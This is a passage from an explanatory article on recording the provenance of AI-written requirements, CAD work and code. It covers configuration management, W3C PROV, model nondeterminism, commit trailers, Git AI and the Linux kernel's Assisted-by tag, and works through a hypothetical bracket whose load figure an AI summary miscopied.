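# Provenance Tracking for AI-Generated Engineering Designs and Code as an Oversight Tool

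## What does engineering configuration management record, and what does AI change?

Provenance tracking means recording how a piece of work was made: the material that went into it, the person or tool that produced it, the instructions and the date. Engineering firms have long kept such records for parts and drawings. They may need to extend them now that language models draft requirements, edit computer-aided design (CAD) files and write code, because somebody may need to check that work long afterwards. TODO Group, a forum for the offices that manage open-source software inside organisations, described a typical case in July 2026. An AI agent submits a fix for a real bug, the automatic checks pass and a maintainer accepts it. Several months later an auditor asks whether a person or a model wrote the code, what instructions guided the work and who approved it. The group believes the designers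 of most software workflows did not plan for all of those questions.

The US Department of Defense developed configuration management in the 1950s for military hardware, and software engineers later adopted it. NASA's *Configuration Management*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes the purpose of the discipline as making changes to a product visible and controlling them, so that the documents always match the product. Two current general standards are ISO 10007, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017), and the *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), from the engineering society SAE International. ISO 10007 is a guidance document in its third edition, which ISO confirmed in 2023, and ISO already has a working draft of a fourth. Both standards list planning and then four functions that the plan governs: identification, change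 control, status accounting and audit.

### The four functions

This section uses a hypothetical example, a metal bracket that carries a load inside a machine. For now, all its designers are human.

Identification means deciding which items to control and giving each a unique label and version. The bracket's drawing, load requirement and load test report each get a number and a revision letter, but a whiteboard sketch does not. Any item controlled this way, whether a requirement, a CAD file, an analysis, a test or a code change, is an artifact. The other functions all depend on the list of controlled items, as NASA notes, and an omission can cause harm much later. *SWE-083*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, describes a project whose team left its instruments' calibration files off the list. Operators then used the wrong calibration file and collected erroneous data.

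A set of artifacts becomes a baseline when the people in charge approve it. ISO defines a baseline as approved information that fixes a product's characteristics at a point in time and serves as the reference from then on. Madachy, Snoderly and colleagues note in *Configuration Management* that a baseline generally changes only through a formal procedure. A product gains several baselines as it matures. NASA normally controls four: a functional baseline for what the whole system must do, an allocated baseline for the share of those requirements assigned to each item, a product baseline with the detail needed to build and accept it, and an as-deployed baseline for the design that is ready to fly.

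Under change control, the formal procedure for revising a design, an engineer who wants to thin the bracket's wall to save weight writes a proposal with reasons, and a board weighs it. If the board agrees, the drawing moves from revision B to revision C, and somebody verifies that the workshop has made the change. Each member of a NASA board has the authority to commit the team they represent. NASA separates major changes, such as those that affect safety or require refitting delivered products, from minor ones that only correct the documents. A project that cannot meet a requirement may instead obtain a waiver, which leaves the baseline unchanged.

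Status accounting is the running record of all this. A customer who finds a cracked bracket can check this record to learn which machines contain revision B and whether a fix is in progress. For each item, NASA asks for the current version and its history, the time of the last update, a summary of what changed, and who changed it. On one mission, stale records led developers to test an outdated version of the software that lacked critical fixes, and the schedule slipped.

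Finally, an audit compares the records with the product. NASA's *SWE-084* distinguishes functional audits from physical ones. In a functional audit, the auditor compares test results with requirements. If the bracket had to hold a certain load, the auditor checks the test report to see whether it did. In a physical audit, the auditor compares the finished part with the approved drawing, checking the hole positions, thickness and material. A part can pass one audit and fail the other. A bracket made of the wrong alloy may still hold the load, and one that matches its drawing may be too weak because the drawing was wrong.

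NASA cautions that auditors should have no direct responsibility for the product and that audits are samplings, "not a look at every record". Its checklist for a functional audit includes checking for a complete two-way chain between the requirements and the design, source code and test procedures. Figures that cross from one organisation's documents into another's deserve particular attention. After the Mars Climate Orbiter mishap, the investigation board recommended a software audit of all data passing between NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and its contractor to check that the data met the specification.

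### Commits and content hashes

Software teams do much of this work with a version control system, a program that stores successive states of a set of files. The most common is Git, which records each change as a commit. O'Reilly's *Basic Git Concepts* explains that a commit holds the names of the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who entered it, along with a date, a message and a pointer to a complete snapshot of the files at that moment. Most commits also point to the one before, so the history forms a chain. NASA accepts such a history as the main status record for a small project.

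Git stores file contents by content hash rather than by filename. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, so it changes if the contents change. *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter of a Git tutorial, gives the example of a file containing the word "sweet" and a line break. Whatever the filename, Git stores the contents under a forty-character name that begins aa823728, and anyone who repeats this gets the same name, because it depends only on the contents and a short header with their type and length. According to *The Git Object Model*, two different objects practically never share a name.

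An auditor can therefore establish that the drawing on the screen is the one the board approved. This does not show that the drawing is correct, because a file with a wrong number in it still has a valid hash.

### The person behind the change

Traditional configuration management takes for granted that a named person made each change, answers for it, and can explain it if an investigator asks. The guidance reflects this assumption throughout. Under SAE's standard, plans identify the participants, their responsibilities and authority, and how the organisation holds them to account. ISO puts its clause on responsibilities and authorities before the one on process. The simple log that NASA suggests for small projects has a column for the responsible person.

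The file also includes the board's reasons, since NASA counts the rationale for each decision among the things to keep. It often leaves out the designer's own reasons, such as why the wall is 5 mm thick and not 6, which table the load came from, and whether the designer had doubts about it. There was little need to write these down while the designer was nearby to ask. Engineers forget things and retire, but an investigator can still start with the name, training record and former colleagues of an engineer who has left.

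### What goes missing when a model made the change

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to input. The user's input is called the prompt, and the output can be prose, code or CAD commands. An agent is a model with tools, such as a file editor and a command line, that works through a task step by step, with or without a person watching. Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it runs on the engineer's own machine and exchanges prompts and outputs with the model over the network. An AI contribution is an artifact that a model wrote or changed, or the part of it that the model supplied.

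A commit that contains an AI contribution can look like any other. Git takes the author's and committer's names from settings on the machine, and by convention these hold some form of personal name, according to Git's documentation. A documentation patch reviewed by Hamano, Git's maintainer, uses the wording "the name by which other humans refer to you" and adds that Git does not enforce any particular form. An agent working on an engineer's laptop may therefore commit under the engineer's name unless the tool adds its own note. The entry is not exactly false, since the engineer's account did make the commit, but it does not identify the actual author.

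The record of the session in which the work took place may also be gone. Claude Code writes a transcript to disk, including the file contents, command output and pasted text that pass through its tools. By default it deletes transcripts after 30 days, though Anthropic exempts sessions from its desktop app. An organisation can lengthen the period, but has to do so before the transcripts are deleted, and a user can switch transcripts off altogether. On the provider's side, Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days as standard, and keeps nothing for organisations that have arranged zero retention. The auditor in TODO Group's example, arriving after several months, could easily find no record in either place. There are good reasons to delete transcripts, since they are unencrypted and include any password that a command prints.

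Machines also tend to last longer than the AI models used to design them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier is dated 29 September 2025, was retired fourteen months later, on 30 November 2026. Requests to a retired model fail, though Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. It also set 30 November as the end date for its stored prompt objects, which let developers keep reusable prompts on its servers. If a record holds only a reference to such a prompt, it can't be used to recover the wording once the service ends. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make past models available again, but it has set no date.

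Renewed access to the model would be of limited help. TODO Group observes that the same prompt run twice may produce different outputs, and a new session starts without the contents of the old one unless someone supplies them. If an investigator asked the model why it had chosen a figure, it would generate a new answer, which might not reflect how the figure was produced. According to the group, it is still possible to verify whether the artifact has changed, which checks ran and who approved the result. The organisation therefore has to record the model, the instructions and the sources at the time of the work, whatever the law or a certification authority may separately require.

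### Provenance, traceability and audit

Such a capture is a provenance record, which is easy to confuse with the traceability links and audits that engineers already have. A provenance record shows where a requirement came from and by what steps. Traceability links artifacts to each other, such as a requirement to the part that satisfies it, and that part to the test that verifies it. An audit checks whether the evidence supports a claim, for example that the bracket can bear its load.

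The terms in use do not always distinguish these. SAE's *Configuration Management Acquisition Requirements for Aeronautics and Space* (2024) refers to the traceability of both products and the data used to produce them, and the latter is close to provenance. The companion report on AI agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists traceable identity and auditability separately among ten principles. Separating them makes sense, because a firm may have a spreadsheet that links every requirement to a test while nobody can tell who wrote the requirements or what they were based on. A firm may also have a perfect record of where a number came from, yet the number may still be wrong because no one checked it against its source.

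### The bracket again, with three AI sessions

Suppose AI systems do the design work on the invented bracket. The customer's source document gives the greatest load in service as 5.4 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of 550 kilograms. In one session, an AI system summarises the document and writes requirement R-12 from the summary. Two digits are swapped in R-12, so it requires the bracket to carry only 4.5 kN. An engineer finds the figure reasonable and approves it, and R-12 enters the baseline.

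A second session sizes the bracket in CAD. It applies a safety factor of 1.5, meaning that the part must be able to bear one and a half times the expected load:

4.5 kN × 1.5 = 6.75 kN

Measured against the load in the source document, the true factor is smaller:

6.75 kN ÷ 5.4 kN = 1.25

A real factor of 1.5 would have required a capacity of 8.1 kN. In a third session, an AI system writes control code for the machine and uses the same 4.5 kN as the load limit, so the same error is now in three artifacts, each of a different type.

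The bracket doesn't break, at least not at first, because it can bear 6.75 kN and the load on it is 5.4 kN. That is half the reserve its designers intended. The bracket also passes its audits. In the functional audit, the load test reaches 6.75 kN, as R-12 and the safety factor require. In the physical audit, the part matches its drawing. The links from R-12 to the CAD file, the code and the test are complete in both directions, and every commit has an engineer's name on it. None of these checks reveals the error, because they all start from R-12, which is itself wrong.

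A tired engineer could also have swapped the digits, but an investigator could then have asked that engineer where the 4.5 came from and checked the document with them. Here, somebody has to think of comparing R-12 with its source, which requires knowing that it came from an AI summary and which document the AI summarized. If only a transcript on a laptop contained that information, then after thirty days the record shows just a requirement, a date and the name of an engineer who did not write it.

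## What must a provenance record of an AI contribution contain?

An investigator who doubts the 4.5 kN figure in requirement R-12 has to find out which document it came from and what happened to it on the way. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such histories. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its terms.

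PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses entities or produces new ones. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. The word is broader than in "AI agent", since a person, a company and a running program can all be agents in PROV.

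An entity is defined as having fixed aspects because things change. A car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may count as two entities, with the drive between them as the activity. Likewise, revisions A and B of R-12 are separate entities, and B derives from A.

### R-12 as a PROV record

The table below gives the history of R-12 in PROV's terms. It assumes an engineer ran the session on 23 September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The arrows follow the wording of each relation, so "summary → summarising" under "was generated by" means that the activity of summarising produced the summary.

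| PROV term | Entry for R-12 |
|---|---|
| Entity | Customer's load document, issue 3, with its content hash |
| Entity | AI-written summary, with its content hash |
| Entity | R-12, revision A, with its content hash |
| Activity | Summarising, 10:04 to 10:06 |
| Activity | Drafting, 10:06 to 10:07 |
| Activity | Approval, two days later |
| Agent | GPT-6 Sol (software) |
| Agent | The engineer who ran the session, by name |
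| Agent | The engineer who approved R-12, by name |
| used | Summarising → load document; drafting → summary; approval → R-12 |
| was generated by | Summary → summarising; R-12 → drafting |
| was derived from | Summary → load document; R-12 → summary |
| was associated with | Summarising and drafting → GPT-6 Sol; approval → the approving engineer |
| was attributed to | R-12 → GPT-6 Sol |
| acted on behalf of | GPT-6 Sol → the engineer who ran the session |

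With this record, the investigator can trace R-12 back to the summary and then to issue 3 of the load document, and compare the figures. If the summary has 5.4, the error arose in drafting, whereas 4.5 means it arose earlier. A record that left out the summary and linked R-12 straight to the load document would still let the investigator find the mistake, but not the step where it happened.

The last row of the table matters for accountability because, in PROV, whoever delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Naming the model as the author of R-12 therefore doesn't release the engineer from that responsibility.

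"Used" and "was derived from" need different evidence. Software can log usage automatically because it only has to record which file the session opened and when. Derivation also requires that the file affected the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting would not normally count as derived from it. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation.

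With language models, it is hard to separate the files an agent read from the files its output derives from. An agent may open twenty files before it writes one line, and any text it has read can affect what it writes. If the firm records all twenty as sources, an error in one of them will later trigger a lot of needless checking, but if it records only the file the model cited, it may miss one that affected the output. It is probably safer to log every file the agent read and to record derivations separately, noting who or what asserted each.

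### The behavioural configuration

PROV is older than today's language models and has no field for a prompt. Its closest equivalent is a plan, an entity that represents the steps an agent intends to follow, but the standard doesn't specify what a plan must contain. A valid PROV record could therefore describe an entire session with only "GPT-6 Sol" and a time.

The missing part is the behavioural configuration, which is everything besides the request that shapes a model's output: the model version, the standing instructions, the tools, the retrieved data and the runtime settings. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) uses a slightly longer list that includes the surrounding source code and the environment. Its premise is that all the other items can change while the source code stays the same.

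An investigator needs both the model version and the date to find out whether a known fault affected the work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed a bug in image encoding that had made the model worse at understanding images, and advised customers to retry affected work. The model's name stayed the same, so if the customer's load document was a scan, an investigator could tell only from the date that the session that produced R-12 is among those to retry. The date would not prove that the bug swapped the digits.

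Standing instructions are the text that an organisation or a tool supplies at the start of every session, such as rules about units and rounding. If they are lost, nobody can tell whether the model broke a good rule or followed a bad one. The firm needs to know which happened to decide how widely to check for errors, because a bad rule about converting loads would affect every requirement drafted under it.

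The list of tools helps establish whether the model misread the figure or received a wrong one. For example, a program that turns scanned pages into text could have passed 4.5 to the model. One list per session may not be enough, because since 30 October developers who use OpenAI's Agents API, a service for running agents, have been able to replace the tools in the middle of a session.

For retrieved data, the investigator will ask whether the model received the right pages. A search might have returned issue 2 of the load document, or issue 3 without the page that gives the load. In long sessions, agent software also condenses earlier material to make room, a step known as compaction, which OpenAI's Agents API now does in the background by default. A log of the files the agent opened would not show whether the model still had access to the original wording when it wrote the requirement.

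Runtime settings include how much reasoning the model does before it answers. If the engineer had turned this down to save money, other requirements from the same week may need rechecking. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a developer can change this setting mid-conversation and send new instructions while the model is still answering, so the record also needs the time of each change and instruction.

The record should include the request and the model's raw output. Engineers tidy up what a model gives them, and without the raw output, an investigator can't tell whether the model swapped two digits or the engineer did so while retyping the requirement.

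### Why a rerun does not replace the record

A provenance record needs more than the prompt and configuration, because running the session again seldom reproduces the output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

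In practice it often does not, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The cause lies in how computers round numbers. msuiche, in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, gives a small example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper line, the computer loses the 0.1 when it rounds the very large sum. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and a provider's server does not always add in the same order. It processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but customers cannot choose which batch their request joins. The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same score, because a change in the last digit can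 then reverse their ranking, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. The texts may differ from there on, since each token depends on those before it.

Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different outputs, which msuiche reports were the same for the first 102 tokens. How often outputs differ depends on the model and set-up. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated prompts at temperature zero gave different outputs about a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time with llama3.1-8b, both small, old models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change the responses, especially in models that reason at length, where a small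 early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't accept a custom temperature, so users can't set it to zero.

Organisations that run a model on their own servers are an exception. SGLang, a program for running models, has a mode that fixes the order of the calculations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, against 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's version. A firm that wanted to replay its design sessions could accept that slowdown, but it would also have to keep the model's weights, the software, matching hardware and every file the model had read.

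Developers can usually no longer run a hosted model once its provider retires it, although OpenAI may offer some of them dedicated capacity after a shutdown. In October 2026, someone asked on OpenAI's developer forum whether anyone still had outputs and logs from GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, which the company had already retired, leaving only what other people had happened to save.

Reruns can still be informative while the model is available. If an investigator repeats the drafting of R-12 a hundred times and the digits are swapped in eight of the drafts, then this configuration is prone to the error and the firm should check its other requirements. But the firm would still need evidence from the session itself to establish what happened on 23 September.

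### Names and content hashes

Records identify much of a configuration by name or number, such as "version 7 of the drafting prompt", but someone can later reassign a name to something else. OpenAI's chat-latest changes by design. It refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026. An entry of "chat-latest" is of little use without the date and a list showing which model the name referred to at the time.

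A content hash can't move in this way, because it depends only on the contents. Azarang calls the two kinds of reference nominal and content-addressed, and describes an organisation whose release file contained both. Every hash in the file was correct, but the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. Azarang also cites a study of the largest public registry of models, in which about 41 per cent of changes to model weights were not reflected in either the name or the documentation.

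A hosted model's customers never receive its weights, so they cannot hash the weights and must rely on the provider's word. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, who said that the company would give a changed model a new name and that chatgpt-4o-latest was the only exception. His claim is believable, since silent changes would annoy paying customers, but an auditor cannot check it. The image bug of September 2026 also shows that a model's behaviour can change under the same name even if the provider does not change the weights. *Silent Updates*, another 2026 study that Azarang cites, looked at nine model providers and seven companies that host models. None of them published anything that would let an outsider verify that the model in service was the one in the documentation.

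Some providers offer partial help. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions system_fingerprint, a field OpenAI has supplied so that developers can track changes on OpenAI's side. The field is worth saving where it exists, although the provider assigns its value and the customer can't recompute it.

The original text cannot be recovered from a hash. If a firm stores the hash of its drafting prompt but loses the prompt, it can use the hash only to confirm a copy that turns up later.

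### What platforms record by default

An August 2026 survey by Azarang, an independent researcher, examined how far 47 platforms keep such records by default. Twenty are delivery platforms, which build, test and release software automatically, and 27 serve models or run agents. Azarang graded each platform on four kinds of record, for 188 cells in all. A cell was graded "default" if the platform makes the record as part of its normal operation, "opt-in" if the user has to switch on a separate feature, and "absent" if the documentation describes nothing of the kind.

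| Record | Default on delivery platforms (of 20) | Default on agent and model platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash of the artifact | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a deployment, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance of builds, models or agents | 0 | 11 |
| Content hash of the behavioural configuration | 0 | 0 |

None of the 27 agent and model platforms hashes the whole behavioural configuration by default, but 16 offer a numbered or named version of it. Anthropic's managed agents have a version number that covers the model, instructions, tools and skills, but it is a counter, not a hash of the contents. Google's Vertex AI keeps unchangeable revisions of an agent, but these contain the addresses of files rather than their contents. On Vercel, a team can change which model answers requests without creating a new deployment. Ollama, which runs models on the user's own machine, comes closest to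 a full hash. Its hash covers the weights, system prompt and parameters, and leaves out only the serving set-up.

Sessions of Anthropic's model Claude graded every cell twice, and the second pass used only the written rules, without access to the first pass's grades. The two passes agreed on 17 of 20 cells for the first five delivery platforms, 55 of 60 for the other fifteen, and 78 of 108 for the agent and model platforms. They agreed in 21 of 27 cases on whether a platform keeps numbered versions. Azarang reports no correction for chance agreement, and chance could account for a fair part of the agreement because there are three possible grades and some are much more common than others.

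The two passes agreed more often on the question behind the main finding, in 20 of 20 cases for delivery platforms and 23 of 27 for the rest. In the four disputed cases, the first pass had graded "default" and the blind pass had not, and Azarang chose the stricter grade each time. The zero therefore depends on not counting a hash of part of the configuration. That rule is reasonable, but a looser one would have given a few platforms credit. Both passes also used the same family of models, so they may share mistakes, and Anthropic's own platform is among those they graded. The survey covers what vendors document, not what their platforms store. Vendors are more likely to overstate their features than to hide them, so the zero is fairly safe, and Azarang treats the 16 as an upper bound.

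An organisation may not need any of this. Azarang concedes that the hash of the source code already identifies the whole configuration if the model is fixed, the prompts are in the source tree, the tools don't change and nothing is retrieved while the system runs. A firm could set up much of its bracket work this way by committing the drafting prompt, the tool definitions and the load document to Git next to R-12. But with a hosted model the firm can fix only the name, so the source hash covers everything except what the provider runs under that name.

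Azarang expected that soon after the survey, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI would close its stored prompts, which carry version numbers, and Agent Builder, its visual tool for assembling agents. OpenAI still listed both closures in mid-November, and *Tested* (Ganglani, 2026), a comparison of agent builders from 28 November, gave the same date for Agent Builder. Whether OpenAI closed both on schedule is unconfirmed.

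OpenAI advises customers to move their prompts into their own application code, where they have more control over review and versioning. This could improve provenance, because a prompt in Git gets a content hash. But customers then have to keep the record themselves, and some will learn this too late. OpenAI closed its older Assistants API on 26 August, and seven weeks later a thread about finding old assistant prompts was active on its forum.

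### Full transcripts or summaries

A firm that keeps its own records must choose between whole transcripts and short summaries of each session. Text transcripts take up little space, so storage is not a strong reason to choose summaries. OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Sol covers prompts of up to 272,000 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, a transcript that long takes up about one megabyte, so about a thousand fit in a gigabyte. Scans and CAD files are far larger, but the firm can store each file once under its hash and refer to it from every session that used it.

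Confidentiality is the more serious objection to keeping the transcript. Besides passwords, it may contain the customer's documents and personal data, all in one searchable file. A summary can leave these out, and people will actually read it.

A summary leaves out the answers to questions that nobody had thought of when it was written. "Drafted R-12 from the customer's load document" would be an accurate summary of the session in September, but it would not help anyone find the swapped digits. If a model writes the summary, it may also introduce a new error of the same kind. Azarang's own work supports keeping the raw material. In a companion study of 30 code repositories, an outside check found that the graders had misread some of the evidence, and Azarang could correct nine grades because the original responses were still on file.

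A firm can combine the two by keeping a short record permanently beside the artifact, with the PROV entries, the configuration and the hashes, and putting the full transcript in an archive that few people can open. The short record includes the transcript's hash, so an investigator can later check that the archived copy is the original. The firm has to remove passwords before computing this hash, because any later edit would change it. PROV also lets a record have its own provenance, which the firm can use to note whether a person or a model wrote the summary.

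How long to keep the transcript depends on the product. A bracket may be in service for decades, but the customer's contract may require the firm to delete the load document when the project ends. The short record should then include the date and reason for the deletion, so that a later investigator does not mistake the deletion for an oversight or an attempt to hide something.

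## How is the origin of AI-written code recorded today?

Developers can already keep a short record of the code's origin in the commit message, in a note that Git attaches to the commit, or in a separate trace file. A finer-grained record needs more tooling, which has to keep working when developers rewrite the repository's history.

### Commit trailers

A commit trailer is a structured line at the end of a commit's message, made of a label, a colon and a value. Software projects used trailers long before language models, for example to name the people who reviewed a change. Some coding agents now add a "Co-Authored-By" line with their own name. For part of 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, asked contributors for an "Assisted-by" line with the agent and the model version. On the bracket's control code it might read:

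`Assisted-by: Codex:gpt-6-sol`

The line takes a few seconds to type and needs no extra software. It is part of the commit, so every copy of the repository includes it. But it applies to the commit as a whole, and doesn't identify the prompt, the session or which lines of code the model wrote.

Spinellis (2026), in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, proposes more detailed trailers that record the tool, the model, a summary of the task, each prompt and response, the number of tokens and the AI's role, such as bug fixing or design. In the paper's example, a developer asks OpenAI's Codex to add a small space below a title and then to increase it, and the commit message includes both prompts. Spinellis wants this record partly so that developers can diagnose faults long after the code was written and find others with a similar cause. However, prompts in a commit message are hard to take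 back. If a firm pasted part of a customer's load document into a prompt, everyone who copied the repository would receive it.

A trailer is also lost if the message that contains it is deleted or replaced. Developers often make many small commits while they work and then squash them, or combine them into a single commit with a new message. Git can offer the old messages as a starting text, but a developer who sees a long list of entries like "fix typo" may well delete them all, including the trailers. Rebasing, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the project, normally copies the messages unchanged. But developers use the same command to combine and reword commits, and one of its options discards the message of any commit it folds into another.

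Even a trailer that remains after commits are squashed can be misleading. If an agent wrote one of the twelve commits and an engineer wrote the other eleven, the trailer applies to all twelve.

### Line by line with Git AI

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that records which agent session wrote each line. According to its documentation, the extension hooks into each supported agent and runs a small command after every tool call that edits or writes a file or runs a shell command. The command compares the files with their state at the previous checkpoint and marks the changed lines as the agent's. If the engineer edits the file by hand between two agent runs, Git AI records those lines as human work. The checkpoints stay in a local folder until somebody commits.

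At the commit, Git AI consolidates the checkpoints into one log and attaches it as a Git note. A note is text that Git stores separately and links to a commit by the commit's hash, so adding one changes neither the message nor the hash. For the bracket's control code, the first part of the note might look like this:

```
control/limits.py
    session_1 1-30,55-80
    session_2 31-54
```

One session wrote lines 31 to 54 and another wrote the rest. Below this list, the note gives each session's agent, model, human author and the address of its full transcript. The transcript is kept outside Git and may be stored on the engineer's machine, in Git AI's cloud or on the firm's own server.

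Notes are normally easier to lose than trailers in a rebase. A commit's hash depends on its message and its pointer to the previous commit, so rebasing or squashing creates commits with new hashes, while the notes stay attached to the old commits. Git AI therefore rewrites the notes after each rebase or squash, typically within a tenth of a second. After a rebase, it copies the attributions that apply to the final text. After a squash, it merges the notes from all the combined commits, so the record still distinguishes the agent's lines from the engineer's. It also transfers the notes when developers exchange code with a shared server.

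Git AI's documentation lists gaps for three commands: `git mv`, which renames a file; `filter-branch`, which rewrites a whole history; and `git replace`, which substitutes one stored object for another. An engineering firm that uses `filter-branch` to purge a password or a customer's confidential document from an old commit could lose attributions for unrelated code. On large teams, hundreds of developers writing to the same set of notes can interfere with each other, so Git AI suggests that these teams move to its hosted store.

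A more basic limitation is that Git AI records only what agents report and does not try to recognise AI writing by its style. This avoids guesswork, but if an engineer pastes code from a chat window into the editor, the change arrives between agent runs and would count as the engineer's own. *Track AI Code all the way to production* (2026), on Git AI's website, answers the question "How accurate is Git AI?" by describing this method and gives no error rate.

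Pasting of this kind may be common. For *Tracybot*, a bachelor's thesis from Gothenburg, Khval, Albu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 people, mostly students, and found that 22 used chat assistants and 15 used agents that generate code. Their tool, Tracybot, links code to prompts through Git, the open-source agent OpenCode and the editor VS Code. It takes snapshots of the working files and groups planning prompts with the prompt that produced the code. This grouping is useful because the last prompt may be no more than "go ahead", with all the reasons in the earlier ones.

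The survey participants judged Tracybot from screenshots. Seventeen of the 24 rated the interface on the intuitive side of a six-point scale, and 21 found the grouping of prompts clear. These opinions of the display come from a convenience sample and don't establish whether the tool would lead an investigator to the right prompt. The problems that came up are probably more informative. The prompts and snapshots take up storage over time, it is hard to divide credit for a line that both a person and a model have edited, and developers worried that managers would use the records to monitor them. Engineers have a reason to work around the recording if their firm uses the records to rank them.

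Git AI's makers joined OpenAI in 2026, and the extension tracks both OpenAI's Codex and its competitors, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini. The version for teams reports the cost of each change, how much of the AI-written code the team later reworks, and which AI session caused an incident. OpenAI therefore owns a tool that customers may use to choose between its coding agent and its competitors'. If the hook for a competitor's agent worked badly, that agent's figures would be wrong, and customers might not notice. The open-source part offers some protection because anyone can inspect how it assigns lines, and a firm that doesn't want its Claude Code transcripts on OpenAI's servers can host them itself.

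### A common format: Agent Trace

A firm that uses several agents will also want their records in one format. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published *Agent Trace* (2026), version 0.1.0, as a draft for comment. It specifies what a record contains and leaves others to build the tools. Each record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the ranges of lines each conversation produced.

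| Part of the record | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | Format version, identifier, time, files | Commit, tool and its version, other metadata |
| File | Path, conversations | None |
| Conversation | Line ranges | Address of the transcript, contributor, related links |
| Line range | First and last line | Content hash, a different contributor |
| Contributor | Type (human, AI, mixed or unknown) | Model |

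So much is optional that a record can meet the draft's requirements and be nearly useless. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record has a time, a file path, lines 1 to 50 and the contributor type "ai". Without the commit, nobody can tell which version of the file those line numbers refer to, and without the model or the transcript's address an investigator has nowhere to go next. (The example is not quite valid either. The draft's own schema calls for a version number in two parts, such as 1.0, and the example has 0.1.0.)

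The format has no dedicated fields for most of the configuration that shapes a model's behaviour. A record can name the model and the tool, but standing instructions, retrieved files and runtime settings would have to go into the free-form metadata or a linked page, where each vendor could arrange them differently.

Cursor's draft deliberately does not track legal ownership or training data, assess code quality, or require a particular interface. Those are sensible limits for a provenance format. The draft also leaves open where to store the records and how to handle rebases and merges, for which Cursor expects solutions to vary between tools. The lack of a rule for rebases is a bigger omission, because a record that points to a commit goes out of date once a rebase replaces the commit. If an agent writes a script that generates code, Cursor asks that tools credit the agent, and suggests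 comparing the files before and after the script runs. Git AI does much the same by taking a checkpoint after each shell command.

### From a faulty line to its session

Suppose the machine with the bracket keeps raising an overload alarm in normal service. An engineer finds the cause on line 61 of `control/limits.py`, which sets the load limit to 4.5 kN. The firm keeps Agent Trace records with the optional fields filled in.

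The engineer first runs `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line. For this line, it gives commit 3e91c07, from 5 October 2026. The engineer then opens the trace record for that commit and file and looks for the range that contains the line.

The engineer can easily look up the wrong line number. The ranges describe the file as it stood at commit 3e91c07, when the faulty line was number 42. Somebody has since added nineteen lines of comments above it, so it is now line 61. Line 42 falls in the range 31 to 54, which belongs to the second session. Line 61 falls in the range 55 to 80, so searching for it leads to the first session, whose transcript contains nothing about load limits. `git blame` can print the original line number, but only with an extra option.

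The second session's transcript shows the engineer that the agent opened requirement R-12 and copied the 4.5 from it. The code matches the requirement, so the error must have been introduced earlier. R-12's own provenance record leads to the AI-written summary and the customer's load document. An "Assisted-by" trailer alone would have given the engineer only the name of a model.

Several ordinary events could have hindered this search. If a colleague had run a program that re-indents the file, `git blame` would have returned the colleague's commit, and the engineer would have had to repeat the search from the commit before it. If the team had squashed its commits without updating the records, commit 3e91c07 might no longer be in the main history. A content hash for the range would then help a tool recognise the same lines in a new place. The transcript's address would be useless if the agent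 had deleted the file after 30 days.

### The Linux kernel adopts a tag and drops it

All this assumes that people want a record of which code AI wrote. In 2026, Linux kernel developers argued publicly for months about whether they wanted one, and raised most of the reasons for and against it.

Contributors to the Linux kernel email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after part of the code. After the 2025 Maintainers Summit, the developer Sasha Levin drafted a policy on AI tools, Levin (2025), in *[PATCH v2] docs*, which was released with Linux 7.0. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) summarises the terms. An AI agent may not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because that line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a contributor's formal statement of the right to submit the code. A person must review the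 AI's output, sign it and take responsibility for it. Patches made with AI help should also carry an "Assisted-by" tag with the agent's name and the model's version, as in the policy's example "Claude:claude-3-opus".
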